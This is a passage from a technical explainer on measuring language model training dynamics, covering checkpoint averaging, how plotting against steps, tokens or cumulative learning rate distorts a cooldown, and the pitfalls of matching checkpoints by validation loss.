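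If the averaged model has a higher loss than the checkpoints that went into it, those checkpoints are probably too different to combine. If a boundary becomes more gradual as the averaging window widens but stays sharp in the individual checkpoints, the averaging has blurred it.

### Steps, tokens or cumulative learning rate

Changing the horizontal axis requires no further training and leaves the measurements unchanged. Plots against steps and tokens have the same shape until the batch size or context length changes, but neither axis accounts for the size of the updates. In *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, the weights changed much more during the stable phase than during the cooldown, in both a language model and the convolutional network. A plot against steps or tokens can therefore make a model seem to settle down just when its operators lower the learning rate.

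The cumulative learning rate corrects for this but distorts a cooldown in the opposite way. The next table shows each quarter of the example cooldown from the section on fitted laws, a linear decay to zero over 10,000 steps.

| Part of the cooldown | Share of steps or tokens | Share of cumulative learning rate | Share of the predicted drop in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 25% | 44% | 20% |
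| Second quarter | 25% | 31% | 28% |
| Third quarter | 25% | 19% | 26% |
| Last quarter | 25% | 6% | 26% |

The last quarter of the cooldown's steps takes up only 6% of the cooldown on the cumulative axis. Relative to the plateau, a steady change in that quarter looks eight times as steep on this axis as it does when plotted against steps, so a gradual change can look sudden. As explained earlier, this axis also doesn't remove the drop in loss.

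### Matching by loss

Another approach is to compare checkpoints with the same validation loss, even if they come from different points in their runs. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) supports this approach by arguing that pretraining loss predicts a model's performance on other tasks regardless of model size or the amount of data. On some tasks, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold. The paper therefore defines an emergent ability as one found only in models with lower loss.

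If loss alone determined a model's abilities, it would be a natural measure of how far the model had developed. Two runs might take very different numbers of steps to reach the same loss, but they would have the same abilities when they did. A transition that occurred at the same loss under many schedules would be a good candidate for an intrinsic one.

A cooldown breaks this correspondence because it lowers the loss without a matching amount of learning. In the worked example, the loss after 50,000 steps at the peak rate and a 10,000-step cooldown is 2.669. By the same formula, a run that stayed at the peak rate would need about 360,000 steps to reach that loss. Matching by loss would therefore pair the cooled-down model with one trained on six times as much text.

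The two models could then differ in any property that doesn't follow the loss. Quantization error is one such property, since it rises during a cooldown while the loss falls. Benchmark scores don't always follow the loss either. When Tian and colleagues compared averaging with a real decay over the last 400 billion tokens, the averaged model had a higher loss (0.697 against 0.675) but also a higher mean benchmark score (63.95 against 62.67). They had several averaging windows to choose from and reported the best checkpoint of each method, which may have helped the averaged model. Among the eight cooled configurations in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, the one with the lowest loss (3.792) had a mean accuracy of 42.9%, while one with a loss of 3.870 had 43.3%, though differences this small are mostly noise in such small models.

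Matching by loss is safer between models that have had the same cooldown, because little of the remaining difference in loss then comes from jitter. The loss also needs to be still falling reasonably fast. Late on the plateau in the worked example, it falls by only about 0.012 nats in 10,000 steps, so a measurement error of 0.005 nats shifts the matched checkpoint by about 4,000 steps.
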